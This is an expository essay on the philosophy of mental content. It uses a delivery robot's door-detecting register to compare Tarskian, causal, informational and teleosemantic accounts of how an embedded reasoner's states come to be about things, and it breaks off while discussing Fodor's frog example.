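# How an embedded reasoner's internal states come to be about the world

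## What it means for an internal state to be about something

Intentionality, in philosophy, is the property of being about something. A belief, a book or a film can be about icebergs or Paris, while icebergs and Paris are not about anything. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, trace the word to the medieval scholastics, who took it from a Latin verb for pointing or aiming. Franz Brentano revived the term in the nineteenth century and argued that all mental phenomena have this property and no physical phenomenon does, so the mental cannot be a kind of physical thing. Many philosophers reject that conclusion. But if a brain or a computer is entirely physical and some of its states are about things, there should be a physical explanation of how those states come to be about them.

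Explaining what makes an internal state about something is harder when the reasoner is embedded, meaning that it is a physical part of the world it reasons about. Its internal states are made of the same kinds of stuff as its surroundings, they are causally connected to nearly everything nearby, and some of them are about the reasoner itself. Something has to determine which of the things a state is connected to is the one it is about.

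### The door register

A small delivery robot works in an office corridor. One cell of its memory, register D, holds a single bit, stored as a high or low voltage. A camera faces the door at the end of the corridor. An open doorway appears in the image as a tall dark patch against a pale wall, and the robot's program sets D high when it finds such a patch. When D is high, the motors drive the robot forward. This usually works, but on some afternoons a cabinet casts a shadow of about that shape across the closed door, D goes high, and the robot drives into the door.

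An engineer would say that D represents the door as open and that on those afternoons D is wrong. That description involves four distinct things. The physical state is a voltage in a particular cell. Its content is what it represents as being the case, here that the door is open. The same voltage in the same cell of another robot might have the content that the battery is low. Reference is the relation between the state, or some part of it, and the thing it is about, in this case that one door. The state's truth condition is how the world must be for the state to be true, which here means that the door has to be open.

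The world meets D's truth condition in the morning but not in the afternoon. D's content is the same at both times, so in the afternoon D misrepresents the world. D also keeps the same referent when it is wrong. If D came to be about the shadow whenever a shadow set it high, it would never be wrong.

A representation is an internal state that stands for something and can be correct or incorrect about it. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) shows how odd this property is by comparing one of Alan Turing's socks with the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". The sock cannot be true or false because, unlike the sentence, it does not represent the world as being any particular way. Given a complete electrical description, D looks much more like the sock. Yet the engineer's remark implies that D is like the sentence, and the puzzle is what could justify that.

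Aboutness also differs from ordinary relations such as sitting next to someone. Dennett and Haugeland point out that a person stays the same person whoever sits beside them, whereas a belief about a frog would be a different belief if it were about a house. Nobody can sit next to something that does not exist, but people have held beliefs about Poseidon and about phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things released. It also matters how the object is described. If Jones is the Mad Strangler, anyone sitting next to Jones is sitting next to the Mad Strangler, but someone who believes Jones is harmless may not believe that the Mad Strangler is. Similarly, if the door at the end of the corridor is also the fire exit, a robot with one register for "end door" and another for "fire exit" could have the two in different states.

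### Tarski's definition of truth and what it leaves out

The logician Alfred Tarski worked out how reference and truth are connected in the early 1930s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the connection with a toy language. In this language, "snow" refers to snow, and a thing satisfies "is white" if and only if it is white. A sentence that joins a name to a predicate is true if and only if what the name refers to satisfies the predicate. With one more rule each for "or" and "not", these few rules specify when each of infinitely many sentences is true.

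The method carries over to machines. Suppose a later model of the robot keeps a table of doors, with entries such as (3, open). Write ref(*n*) for the thing that the number *n* refers to, and ext(*F*) for the set of things that the label *F* applies to. Then

(*n*, *F*) is true if and only if ref(*n*) ∈ ext(*F*).

This is exact, but it does not explain why 3 refers to the door at the end of the corridor rather than the kitchen door.

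*Tarski's Theory of Truth* (Field, 1972) made that gap famous. Before Tarski, many scientifically minded philosophers had thought that truth and denotation had no place in a scientific picture of the world. Tarski seemed to have shown otherwise, since his definitions contained no unexplained semantic words. Field replied that Tarski had reduced truth to what names denote and what predicates apply to, but had then defined those notions only by listing cases. In the list for German, a name denotes a thing if and only if the thing is France and the name is "Frankreich", or the thing is Germany and the name is "Deutschland", and so on for every other name.

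Field draws a comparison with valence, the number that sums up how a chemical element combines with others. A chemist of the late nineteenth century could have defined valence by listing every element with its number, such as potassium +1 and sulphur −2. Every line would have been correct, but nobody understood valence any better until scientists traced it to the structure of atoms. Field adds that if such lists were enough, even witchcraft would be compatible with physics, so long as witches cast only finitely many spells, because one could list each witch with her victim. A list of what names refer to also needs rewriting whenever speakers coin a name, and it can't be used to work out what would have been the case if people had used "Germany" for France.

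Some philosophers have resisted the demand for a physical account of how words connect to things. One objection, which Field associates with W. V. Quine, is that sentences like "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white" already make the word "true" clear enough, and that anyone who wants more is trying to attach language to reality from a standpoint outside both. Field denied wanting any such standpoint. He argued that, on our own theory of the world, a non-physical connection between words and things would be very surprising, so "without such accounts our conceptual scheme breaks down from the inside". Similarly, the word "gene" was clear before anyone knew what genes consisted of, but chemistry was still needed to show that genes fitted into the physical world.

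Donald Davidson and John McDowell resisted Field's objection differently. On Hoffmann's reconstruction in *The Semantic Theory of Truth*, they held that reference is a theoretical posit that helps a theory get the truth of whole sentences right, and that there is nothing further about it to explain. Hoffmann finds this unconvincing, because a notion can help explain other things and still need explaining. Physicists, for example, use atoms to explain the behaviour of large objects and use smaller particles to explain atoms. Hoffmann still defends Tarski, but does so by giving up the demand that physics should define reference. Field later abandoned the objection when he became a deflationist, someone who holds that there is little more to truth than the "snow is white" sentences.

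Whoever is right about English, the register is a harder case for the deflationist. A person who already uses the word "snow" can write down what it refers to without doing any research, but nobody speaks in voltages. To write the matching clause for D, one must first know that D translates as "the door is open". Correct translation is a semantic notion, and Field noted that Tarski relied on it in choosing his clauses and never reduced it. If the deflationist replies that the translation is ours to make, then D gets its meaning from a translator, whose own thoughts must be about doors.

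### Why a map needs a reader

The same difficulty arises in the most familiar picture of belief, in which a belief is a map and its subject is the territory. *Teleosemantics!* argues that this picture commits a homunculus fallacy, which means explaining what a mind can do by placing a smaller mind inside it that can do the same thing. A blue line on paper represents a river because someone drew it as a river and someone else will read it as one. If the map is in the head, something still has to read it. If that reader is a further set of beliefs, those beliefs must be about the map and the river, so they need a reader too.

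The robot could have a diagnostic register, E, that goes high when a checking routine classifies D as a door signal. But E is another voltage, so whatever was puzzling about D is also puzzling about E. The motors, by contrast, take D as input and turn without needing to understand it, so a state can have a user that doesn't interpret it.

A defender of this view can say that the correspondence between map and territory exists whether or not anybody reads the map. *Teleosemantics!* answers that information is relative to someone's probabilities, and that matching parts of the map to parts of the world is relative to someone's way of dividing up the world. Those replies seem open to challenge; one could, for instance, take the probabilities to be long-run frequencies in the corridor. The essay's objection to fit is harder to answer. If a map means whatever it fits best, then accidental resemblances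 will count, and false belief becomes difficult to describe, since error is lack of fit. A blindfolded person who is in Paris and thinks they are in London may have a detailed picture of their surroundings that is all wrong. The defender would say that years of accurate beliefs tie the picture to London. Perhaps they do, but it is not obvious that the accurate beliefs must always outweigh the false ones, and on this view the meaning of each part of the map depends on all the other parts.

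There is also the question of direction. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and it is symmetric:

I(D; door) = I(door; D).

On average, you learn exactly as much about the door from the state of the register as you learn about the register from the state of the door. But the door is not about D, even though D is about the door. The essay addresses this asymmetry with teleosemantics, the family of theories in which a state's content depends on what some process selected or optimised it to do.

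### Original and derived meaning

Perhaps the robot's designers supply the direction and everything else. Dennett and Haugeland give the example of an encyclopedia, which contains information about thousands of things only because people make it and use it for that purpose. If it is turned into a program that answers typed questions, a naive user may feel that someone is in there, but the answers still get their meaning from the people who built the program. A state has derived meaning when its meaning comes from users or makers whose own states already mean something, and original meaning when it does not depend on them in this way.

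Their other example is a soft-drink machine that accepts American quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a certain state, and a worthless slug sometimes puts it into the same state, which counts as a mistake. Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 were made from the same metal stock as quarters, so standard machines could not distinguish the two. If the machine is shipped to Panama and used to accept quarter-balboas, its mechanism is unchanged, but the American quarter now counts as a slug, because what counts as an error depends on how the machine is used.

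A designer may not be able to make a state mean just anything. Cappelen and Dever imagine a stop-sign detector that blinks a red light, and a programmer who privately decides, without changing the code, that the light will now mean a giraffe is present. It would be strange to conclude that the device has become a giraffe detector that works very badly. What a state means seems to change when the device is given a new job, as in Panama, but not when someone privately changes their mind. If that is right, a device's states borrow their meaning from what people do with the device at least as much as from what people have in mind.

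In the same book, a sceptic named Alfred suggests dropping the subject. He says that a pedestrian detector is a tool like a hammer, that it should make the driver swerve, and that whether its beep means anything is of no interest. The philosopher in the dialogue replies that people learn things from detectors but not from hammers, and that talk of content is exactly as dispensable for AI systems as it is for people. This reply does not refute Alfred, and Cappelen and Dever do not claim to have done so, but it makes his position harder to accept, since few would give up saying that other people have beliefs about things.

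Philosophers dispute whether anything has original meaning. John Searle, Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, among others, hold that human thoughts have it and vending machines do not. Dennett and Haugeland think it more promising to deny that even human thoughts have it. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) argues that Dennett's case against original meaning fails for the contents of thoughts. Unless the borrowing of meaning goes on forever or runs in a circle, it must end either in states that have meaning of their own or in a process, such as natural selection, that has no thoughts. Either way, we need an explanation of meaning that does not start from an interpreter.

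### Cartesian agents and embedded reasoners

Formal theories of rational agents have mostly avoided the problem by placing the agent outside its environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in it. AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent, resembles Alexei. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to influence. She has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and change herself, and is made of parts like those around her. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic". They are also called Cartesian agents, meaning that a theorist models them as standing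 outside their environment and connected to it only by input and output channels.

Reference looks easy in Alexei's case because the set-up specifies which things are the game and which channel carries information about it. A theorist can therefore declare that Alexei's states are about the game instead of explaining what makes them about it.

The robot is in Emmy's position. Light from the door crosses the corridor, enters a lens and moves charge on a chip, and after some arithmetic a voltage changes in D. Every link in this chain is a physical event in the same building, and none marks where the outside world begins. A technician with a probe could set D directly. The robot might well also have a register recording that D is unreliable in the afternoon, and that register's state would be about a part of the robot.

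A reasoner smaller than its world cannot store a full copy of it, so its world-model, the part that generates its expectations about its surroundings, must be coarse. It will represent things like doors and corridors and leave out most of what is there. A better model may later divide the world up differently. The kinds and properties used to state a model or a goal are its ontology. Demski and Garrabrant list "ontological crises" among the open problems for embedded agents. In such a crisis, an agent discovers that its model, or even its goal, was stated in a different ontology from the world's own.

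### Five tests for an account of reference

Suppose, then, that someone proposes an account of what makes D about the door. It should pass five tests.

1. It must allow error. When the shadow sets D high, D should still have the content that the door is open, and should be false.

2. It must pick out one thing and not many. A high D goes along with an open door, but also with a dark patch in the camera image, with a pattern of charge on the sensor, and with the condition "open door or door-shaped shadow". If D's content were that last condition, D would be correct every afternoon, so an account that fails here is likely to lose error too. Some looseness may be tolerable. It would be no great loss if nothing settled whether D means "the door is open" or "the door is not shut".

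3. It must explain why D is about the door and the door is not about D. Any measure that comes out the same in both directions will need something added to it.

4. It must presuppose no interpreter. An account may mention designers, owners and motors as physical systems that do things to D or because of D. It may not take for granted what any of them understands by D.

5. It must survive a change of world-model. Suppose an update replaces "open" and "shut" with the angle of a hinge, and the robot's goals still mention open doors. The account should settle whether the old states and the new ones concern the same door, and what has carried over. It should not guarantee that something always does, because sometimes, as with phlogiston, a better model leaves nothing for the old term to refer to.

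## Causal links and information

An obvious explanation for why register D is about the door is that the open door causes D to go high. Causation has the direction that aboutness needs, since a high D does not open the door. It also picks out one thing better than resemblance does. Dennis Stampe, whose 1977 paper started much of the modern discussion, asked what makes a photograph a picture of Judy when she has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph looks equally like both of them, and a bad one may look like neither. It is a photograph of Judy because she played the right causal part in producing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, much of the work since then has gone into specifying what the right part is.

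### Names and kinds

Saul Kripke gave a causal account of proper names in his 1970 lectures, later published as *Naming and Necessity*. Someone first fixes the reference of a name, for instance by pointing at a baby and naming her. Other people learn the name, intend to use it for the same person, and pass it on. A speaker who learns the name through this chain refers to that person, even if the speaker knows almost nothing about her.

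On the rival view, a name refers to whoever fits the description the speaker associates with it. Kripke replied that many people know only one thing about Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose that an unknown man called Schmidt really proved it and Gödel stole the manuscript. Then these people have a false belief about Gödel, whereas the description view implies that they have a true belief about Schmidt.

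Gareth Evans found cases in which the causal chain behind a name leads back to something the name no longer refers to. "Madagascar" named part of the African mainland until Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard and used it for the island, which is what it refers to now. Evans suggested looking at what caused most of a speaker's beliefs rather than how the speaker came by the name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Reference* describe his cases as a persistent difficulty for causal theorists and cite Eliot Michaelson's 2023 defence of the causal theory.

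Hilary Putnam (1975), in *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, made a related argument about words for kinds of stuff. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet like Earth except that its lakes contain a liquid he called XYZ, short for a long chemical formula, instead of H₂O. At normal temperatures and pressures, nobody can tell XYZ from water without chemistry, and in 1750 no chemist on either planet could have detected the difference. Oscar₁ on Earth and Oscar₂ on Twin Earth had the same thoughts and feelings that year, and each called the liquid in his lakes "water". Putnam held that the word nevertheless referred to H₂O when Oscar₁ used it and to XYZ when Oscar₂ did. If so, a word's reference depends on more than the psychological state of the person using it.

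Putnam argues that "water" did not apply to XYZ even in 1750, against the possible reply that it applied to both liquids until chemists narrowed it. He starts from how people teach the word. Someone points at a glass and says "this is water", which means that anything is water if it is the same liquid as this. It can take any amount of scientific work to find out what counts as the same liquid. So an English speaker of 1750 who called XYZ "water" would have made a mistake that later chemists could correct. The definition can also be withdrawn, for example if the glass turns out to contain gin.

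Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that he had the same concept of both. His word "elm" still referred to elms, because other speakers could tell the difference and he relied on them. He called this the division of linguistic labour. It is harder to say whether a program trained on other people's writing can rely on them in this way.

As a simple version of Twin Earth, suppose two robots from the same production line work in matching corridors in different buildings. They could have the same voltage in every cell, yet their D registers would be about different doors. A technician who examined only the circuits could not tell which door each register was about. An embedded reasoner has a similar problem if it tries to discover what its states refer to by examining only those states.

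But this account of words relies on thoughts that are already about things. Someone who points at water also points at a glass and a wet surface, so the learner has to understand that the word refers to the liquid. In Kripke's chain, each speaker has to intend to use the name as the previous speaker did. An explanation of D cannot begin with such thoughts, because it is meant to show how a physical thing could have any.

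### The information in the register

Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) starts from the mathematical theory of information. According to *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, a page from California State University, Long Beach, Dretske's condition is that a state represents an object or property if and only if the probability of that object or property, given the state, is 1.

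The robot's register does not meet this condition. Suppose that the door is open 20% of the time, that D goes high 90% of the time when the door is open, and that it goes high 10% of the time when the door is closed. Then

P(high) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

P(open | high) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69.

A high register raises the probability that the door is open from 20% to 69%. The mutual information between the register and the door is the uncertainty about D minus the uncertainty about D that remains once you know the state of the door. A register that is high 26% of the time has an uncertainty of 0.83 bits. If you know whether the door is open, D is still a 90/10 matter either way, which is 0.47 bits. So

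I(D; door) = 0.83 − 0.47 = 0.36 bits.

The uncertainty about the door is 0.72 bits, and reading the register removes about half of it on average. When D is high, the door is open 69% of the time, which is useful to a robot, but the strict condition requires 100%. Under that condition, a high D never represents the door as open, even on mornings when the open door caused D to go high.

If the requirement were lowered to, say, 90%, a system could represent each of two doors as open without representing both as open. Two independent registers could each make it 90% likely that its own door was open, while the pair made it only 81% likely that both were. Any fixed threshold also makes a register's content depend on how often its door is open. If people started keeping D's door closed 98% of the time, a high reading would make it only 16% likely that the door was open, although nothing in the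 robot or its way of detecting doors had changed. D would still seem to be about the door, but most of its high readings would now be false.

Keeping the requirement at 1 creates a worse problem. If a state represents only what is certain to be so when the state occurs, it can never be wrong. Philosophers call this kind of meaning natural meaning. Colleen's spots, for example, mean measles in this sense only if she has measles. The sentence "Colleen has measles" can keep its meaning when she is well, so it can be false. D should also be able to be wrong, but the strict condition rules this out.

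Dretske tried to account for error by appealing to a learning period. A teacher trains an animal until some state of its brain occurs in response to dogs and not to foxes or stuffed dogs. From then on the state has the function of indicating dogs, so it is a mistake if a fox sets it off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jerry Fodor objected that there is no principled point at which learning stops. He also pointed out that if a fox had turned up just before the end of training, it would have set off the state too, so one could equally well say that the animal had learned to detect anything that is either a dog or a fox.

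Similarly, the robot's engineers may have tested it only in the mornings, but in an afternoon test the shadow would have sent D high. They could truthfully answer that they were trying to build a door detector, but that explains what D is about by what the engineers were thinking about.

### The nearest cause and the disjunction

Another repair is to drop the threshold and say that a state is about whatever it carries the most information about. Suppose that all of D's false alarms come from door-shaped shadows on the closed door, and that every such shadow sends D high. The program sets D high exactly when it finds a dark patch in the light reaching the sensor. The candidates then compare as follows.

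| What D might be about | Its probability when D is high | Information D carries about it |
|---|---|---|
| The door is open | 69% | 0.36 bits |
| The door is open or has a door-shaped shadow on it | 100% | 0.72 bits |
| There is a dark patch in the light at the sensor | 100% | 0.83 bits |

The door comes last. The light comes first because it settles D completely, so D carries as much information about the light as it can carry about anything. This does not depend on the particular numbers. Since the door affects D only by way of the light, a theorem called the data processing inequality guarantees that

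I(D; door) ≤ I(D; light).

The distance problem is that if a state is about whatever it is most informative about, a distant cause can never be a better candidate than the nearest one. The second row of the table shows what Fodor named the disjunction problem. Whenever something other than dogs can produce the "dog" state, a theorist can avoid admitting a mistake by saying that the state means "dog or one of those other things". D is never wrong if it means either its nearest cause or this disjunction.

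Stampe proposed counting only the causes that operate under normal conditions. This might exclude a cabinet's shadow as abnormal lighting, but it doesn't exclude the nearest cause, the dark patch, which is present under normal conditions too. Fodor also objected that even if D means "the door is open" in good light, a theorist still has to explain why it means the same in bad light, since it could just as well mean "open door or shadow" in the afternoons. Another idea is that D has the function of detecting open doors because some process selected it for that, so going high without an open door is a failure to perform that function.

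Rupert (1999), in *The Best Test Theory of Extension*, also relied on causes, but considered how often a kind causes a mental term rather than how often the term is caused by that kind. Perhaps only 5% of a person's "horse" thoughts are caused by horses, since most come from conversation or other thoughts. But when horses cause the person to have any thought, it is nearly always "horse", whereas cows very rarely cause "horse". Rupert called the proportion of a kind's effects on a person's thought that are a given term its success rate for that term, and held that a basic mental term for a natural kind refers to the kind with the highest success rate.

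If we treat high and low as two terms, open doors have a success rate of 90% for "high" and closed doors have a rate of 10%. These rates don't depend on how often people leave the door open, so Rupert's measure avoids that trouble with thresholds. But dark patches have a success rate of 100%. Rupert's theory covers only natural kinds, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a defender could exclude sensory patterns because they are not natural kinds. That may work for horses, but not for the robot, because open doors are not a natural kind either.

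### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution, which he published in 1987 and refined in 1990, is that mistakes depend on correct uses in a way that correct uses do not depend on mistakes. A fox at dusk makes someone think "dog" only because dogs make them think "dog". Write "X" for a symbol in the head and X for the kind of thing in question. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's statement of the theory, "X" means X if three conditions hold:

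1. It is a law that Xs cause "X"s.
2. If anything that is not an X also causes "X"s, its doing so depends on Xs causing "X"s, and not the other way round.
3. The dependence holds at a time and is not a matter of what happened earlier.

Fodor used "law" to mean a generalisation that can have exceptions, like those in geology. The second condition concerns what would happen if each law were broken in turn. If dogs no longer made people think "dog", foxes would not either. But if people learned to recognise foxes in bad light, so that foxes no longer made them think "dog", dogs still would. The fox law therefore depends on the dog law, and a "dog" thought caused by a fox is a mistake. The law that dogs or foxes cause "dog" thoughts also depends on the dog law, so "dog" does not mean "dog or fox". The third condition excludes cases like Pavlov's dogs, which salivated at a bell only because food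 had made them salivate before. Without this condition, salivation might count as meaning food.

In the robot, both the open door and the shadow act on D through the dark patch:

open door → dark patch → D high

shadow → dark patch → D high

There are two ways to stop open doors from sending D high. One is to reprogram the robot to ignore dark patches. Shadows would then stop sending D high too, which is the result Fodor needs. The other is to light the space behind the door brightly, so that an open doorway no longer looks dark. The shadow on the closed door would then still send D high, so its effect on D would not depend on open doors. Fodor needs a reason to consider the first change and ignore the second.

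The dark patch, by contrast, satisfies Fodor's conditions. If dark patches no longer sent D high, open doors wouldn't either. But the bright light breaks the link from door to register and leaves the link from patch to register intact. So D is about the patch by Fodor's test. Fodor discussed a parallel problem for a person who recognises dogs by a single visual pattern. Real animals recognise a dog by many sights and sounds, which creates a different problem. Each sight or sound can cause the "dog" state whether or not the others can, and dogs can cause it without any particular one of them. So no causal law is basic, and the state has no meaning under Fodor's conditions.

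Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa raised a different difficulty in 1994. A drug or an electrode could directly trigger almost any brain state, including D, and its power to do so would not depend on dogs' power to do so. If such causes count, hardly any state meets the second condition. Adams and Aizawa, among others, also questioned why the dependence should exist at all, since brain states are electrochemical events that many things could produce. Foxes cause "dog" thoughts only because dogs do, and the natural explanation is that "dog" means dog and people mistake foxes for dogs, but that explanation assumes the meaning Fodor was trying to explain.

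The Gifford Archives' *A Theory of Reference*, a lecture on Fodor's theory, draws several objections from ordinary words. People who pretend to be soldiers cause others to say "soldier". If they didn't, it might be because everyone could spot an impostor, but it is at least as plausible that the word would mean something else, and then real soldiers would not cause people to say it either. If so, each causal link depends on the other. Another example is an invented word, "superbillionaire", for someone with at least a hundred billion dollars. If the few people who have that much hide it and avoid the word, perhaps no superbillionaire ever causes anyone to say it. The word would still refer to them because of its definition. Fodor could restrict the theory to words without definitions, but one has to interpret a language to find out which words those are.

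The word "cause" is also a problem, because which factor people single out as the cause depends on what interests them, and being interested in something requires being able to think about it. When a pressure cooker with a stuck valve explodes, people say that the stuck valve caused it and do not mention the absence of holes elsewhere in the pot, although the explosion needed both. Fodor could avoid this problem by counting every contributing factor as a cause. But the Gifford Archives lecture points out that the past habits of English speakers would then be among the causes whenever anyone says "cat". Cats would not make people say "cat" without those habits, while the habits would still affect what people say if "cat" meant something else, and this is the reverse of the dependence Fodor needs.

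Frances Egan, in a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, concluded that no existing informational or selection-based account picks out content as fine-grained and determinate as people assume mental content to be. Some of that precision hardly matters for the robot, but a theory that cannot distinguish the door from the dark patch cannot explain why D was wrong in the afternoon.

### Physical, mathematical and mixed claims

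Causal theories also don't explain how a mental "+" can mean addition, because the addition function has no location and cannot cause the symbol to occur. Causal theorists usually reply that their conditions are sufficient for meaning but not necessary, so mathematical symbols can get their meaning in some other way. In *Causal Reference* and its sequel, *Mixed Reference*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012) proposed that physical claims refer through causal links, mathematical claims refer through axioms, and many everyday claims need both.

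In Yudkowsky's physical example, someone goes outside at various times and senses either brightness and warmth together or darkness and coolness together. To explain the pattern, the person infers a latent (unobserved) variable called "Sun", which is 1 when it causes brightness and warmth and 0 when it causes darkness and coolness. Yudkowsky argues that the thought "Sun = 1" is about the sun, and not an anteater in Venezuela, because "Sun" is the cause of those sensations in the person's model, and tracing their real causes leads to the sun. Probabilities then determine which value matches which state. If a visible sun has a 95% chance of causing the sensation of brightness, "Sun = 1" corresponds to a visible sun.

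This partly solves the distance problem. In the model, "Sun" is a common cause of what the eyes and the skin detect. The light on the retina does not warm the skin, so whatever fits the model must be further out than the retina. It need not be as far out as the sun, because the sunlight arriving where the reasoner is also causes both sensations. Only a richer model could distinguish the sun from that sunlight.

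Yudkowsky also describes a case in which reference fails. Suppose our universe is a computer program with two hidden variables that have no effect on anything else. Whenever a certain man sneezes, the program sets one of them to 1 and the other to a different value. If the man wonders whether some variable gets set to 1 when he sneezes, nothing makes his thought about one of these variables rather than the other. People can still refer to things that no longer affect them, such as a spaceship that has passed beyond the cosmological horizon, from which no signal will ever return. They can do so because they saw people build it and have good evidence that matter does not vanish.

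Mathematical claims need no causal links. On Yudkowsky's view, they are true or false of structures that axioms specify. For ordinary arithmetic, these are the Peano axioms, which define the counting numbers. In his example of a claim that mixes mathematics with physical fact, a table has two apples in one pile and three in another, and someone says that the product of the two numbers is six. The claim depends partly on the apples, because taking one away would make it false, but there is no physical six on the table, only five apples.

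To work out its truth condition, one starts with the experience of seeing apples and traces its causes back to the table. Next one needs a rule for which arrangements of particles count as apples. Then one counts each pile and multiplies. If *a*(*w*) and *b*(*w*) are the numbers of apples in the two piles when the world is in state *w*, the claim is true in *w* if and only if

*a*(*w*) × *b*(*w*) = 6.

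The claim that the sizes of two piles of apples multiply to six is true if the piles hold two and three apples. It would also be true if they held one and six. If the larger pile in the first case had only two apples, the product would be 2 × 2 = 4 and the claim would be false. Causal links determine which piles the claim is about, and arithmetic determines what follows from their sizes.

*Mixed Reference* treats claims about what would have happened in the same way. No actual arrangement of particles is a world in which open doors fail to send D high. To evaluate such a claim, one cuts a link in a causal model of the actual robot and recalculates the rest. Fodor's test gave two answers for the shadow because there are two links to cut. Reprogramming the robot cuts the link between the patch and the register, and lighting the space behind the door cuts the link between the door and the patch.

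Yudkowsky suggested that everything meaningful can eventually be put into physical and logical terms like these. One objection is that his account gives the truth conditions of thoughts without explaining how a brain state comes to have them. The tracing procedure begins with someone who already has the hypothesis that "Sun" causes brightness. In a brain, that hypothesis is a pattern of connections between cells, and something must make the pattern a claim about causes. If the answer is that the brain uses the pattern to predict sensations, then what the pattern means depends partly on how the brain uses it, and the account needs to specify which uses count. The axioms raise the same difficulty. Yudkowsky notes that a person has to quote them in their own brain to pin down the right product, so something must also make certain brain states a quotation of those axioms and not of others.

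## What a state was selected to do

A pineal gland too damaged to secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. Teleosemantics relies on this feature of functions to explain how D can be wrong on shadowy afternoons and still mean that the door is open.

Most teleosemanticists define a part's function as whatever earlier parts of the same type did that led natural selection to preserve the type. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping is a function, because that is what helped animals survive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), many philosophers think that other processes, such as learning by reward, can also give things functions. Otherwise few human concepts would have functions, since most are too new for evolution to have shaped them.

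Function alone does not solve the distance problem. In 1986 Dretske discussed ocean bacteria that oxygen kills. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which leads them down into mud with little oxygen. Someone who holds a bar magnet above the bacteria can draw them up to their deaths. The bacteria's magnets are then in error only if their function is to indicate water without oxygen, because they have correctly indicated the direction of the local field. Selection can't separate the function of indicating such water from that of indicating magnetic north, because the bacteria reach the mud by following the field.

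Dretske answered that a creature can represent a distant thing, and not the nearer signs of it, only if it can learn any number of new ways to detect that thing, because then there is no fixed list of nearer signs for the state to be about. But this seems to rule out anything an animal perceives by instinct, and Dretske later appears to have dropped it as a general requirement.

### Producers and consumers

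Ruth Millikan's solution, first published in 1984, was to consider what uses a state as well as what causes it. On her account, every representation has a producer that makes it and a consumer that responds to it, and selection or learning has shaped the two to work together. For example, a beaver that notices danger (the producer) slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers (the consumers) dive. Diving helped beavers survive when there was danger and wasted energy when there was not, so a splash means that there is danger at that place and time.

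To find the content of a state by Millikan's method:

1. Identify the consumer's function, which is what earlier consumers of its type did that led selection to preserve them.
2. Look at the past occasions on which they did it and so contributed to their own preservation.
3. Ask what the state had to correspond to on those occasions for the consumer's response to work. That is the state's content.

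Millikan calls the circumstances of these past successes "Normal", with a capital letter because they may be unusual. For example, the function of sperm is to reach an egg, though very few do.

Suppose that nobody decided what the robot's motors should do when D goes high. The engineers installed many rules at random, and an automatic routine discarded the ones that resulted in little weight on a parcel scale in the room behind the door. The rule that survived drives the robot forward when D is high and keeps it still when D is low. The camera and its program are the producer of D, and the motors are the consumer.

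With the figures used earlier, D goes high on 26 trips out of 100. The door is open on 18 of them and has a shadow on it on the other 8. The rule survived because the robot got through the doorway on those 18 trips, despite the 8 collisions. Driving forward worked on the 18 trips because the door was open. A high D therefore means that the door is open, even though 8 of the 26 high readings (31%) are false.

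The dark patch of light was present on all 26 trips, including the 8 that were not successful, and a patch of light does not let a robot through a doorway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about frogs, which cannot live on retinal images or on light reflected from their prey. Asking what the consumer needed gives us a reason that measures of information could not provide to conclude that the state is about the door rather than its nearer signs.

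Nor does Millikan's account need a threshold of reliability. Suppose that getting through the door is worth *b* to the robot's score and hitting it costs *c*. Over 100 trips, driving forward whenever D is high gains 18*b* and loses 8*c*, so the rule does better than staying still if

18*b* > 8*c*, or *b* > 0.44*c*.

If the door had been open on only 2% of trips, about 84% of high readings would have been false. The rule could still have survived if *b* had been more than about 5.4 times *c*, and a high D would still have meant that the door was open. Similarly, beavers can tolerate many false alarms if missing a predator gets them killed.

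Many states have no predecessors exactly like them. A honey bee that has found nectar dances to tell other bees where the nectar is, and the length and direction of part of the dance match the nectar's distance and direction. A bee may perform a dance that no bee has performed before. The new dance gets its content from the rule that matched earlier dances to places and so explains why the bees that followed those dances found food. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) says that such items have derived functions, which come from the functions of the devices that produce them. On the same principle, a new entry in the robot's table of doors could represent a newly fitted door.

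A high D also makes the motors run, so it could equally mean "drive forward". Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, uses Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list. If the list doesn't match what is in the bag, the mistake is in the bag when the list is a shopping list and in the list when it is an inventory. Millikan holds that some simple representations both describe how things are and direct what to do about it. If D is one of these, it is still false on shadowy afternoons, because its description of the door is false.

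### What the frog's state means

A frog shoots out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. In the wild these are usually edible insects, but the frog also snaps at small lead pellets. The brain state that triggers the tongue might mean that there is a fly, that there is food, or that there is a small, dark, moving thing. Which of these it means determines when the state is true or false.

| What sets off the state | "Fly" | "Food" | "Small, dark, moving thing" |
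|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | True | True | True |
| An edible beetle | False | True | True |
| A lead pellet | False | False | True |
| An experimenter's hand | False | False | False |

Fodor argued in 1990 that selection cannot settle what a state is about. Suppose the flies in a pond are the only small, dark, moving things there. If snapping at flies helped frogs to survive, so did snapping at small, dark, moving things. We can then describe the frog's mechanism as a detector of flies or as a detector of small, dark, moving things. If its content depends on which description we choose, biology has not explained that content.

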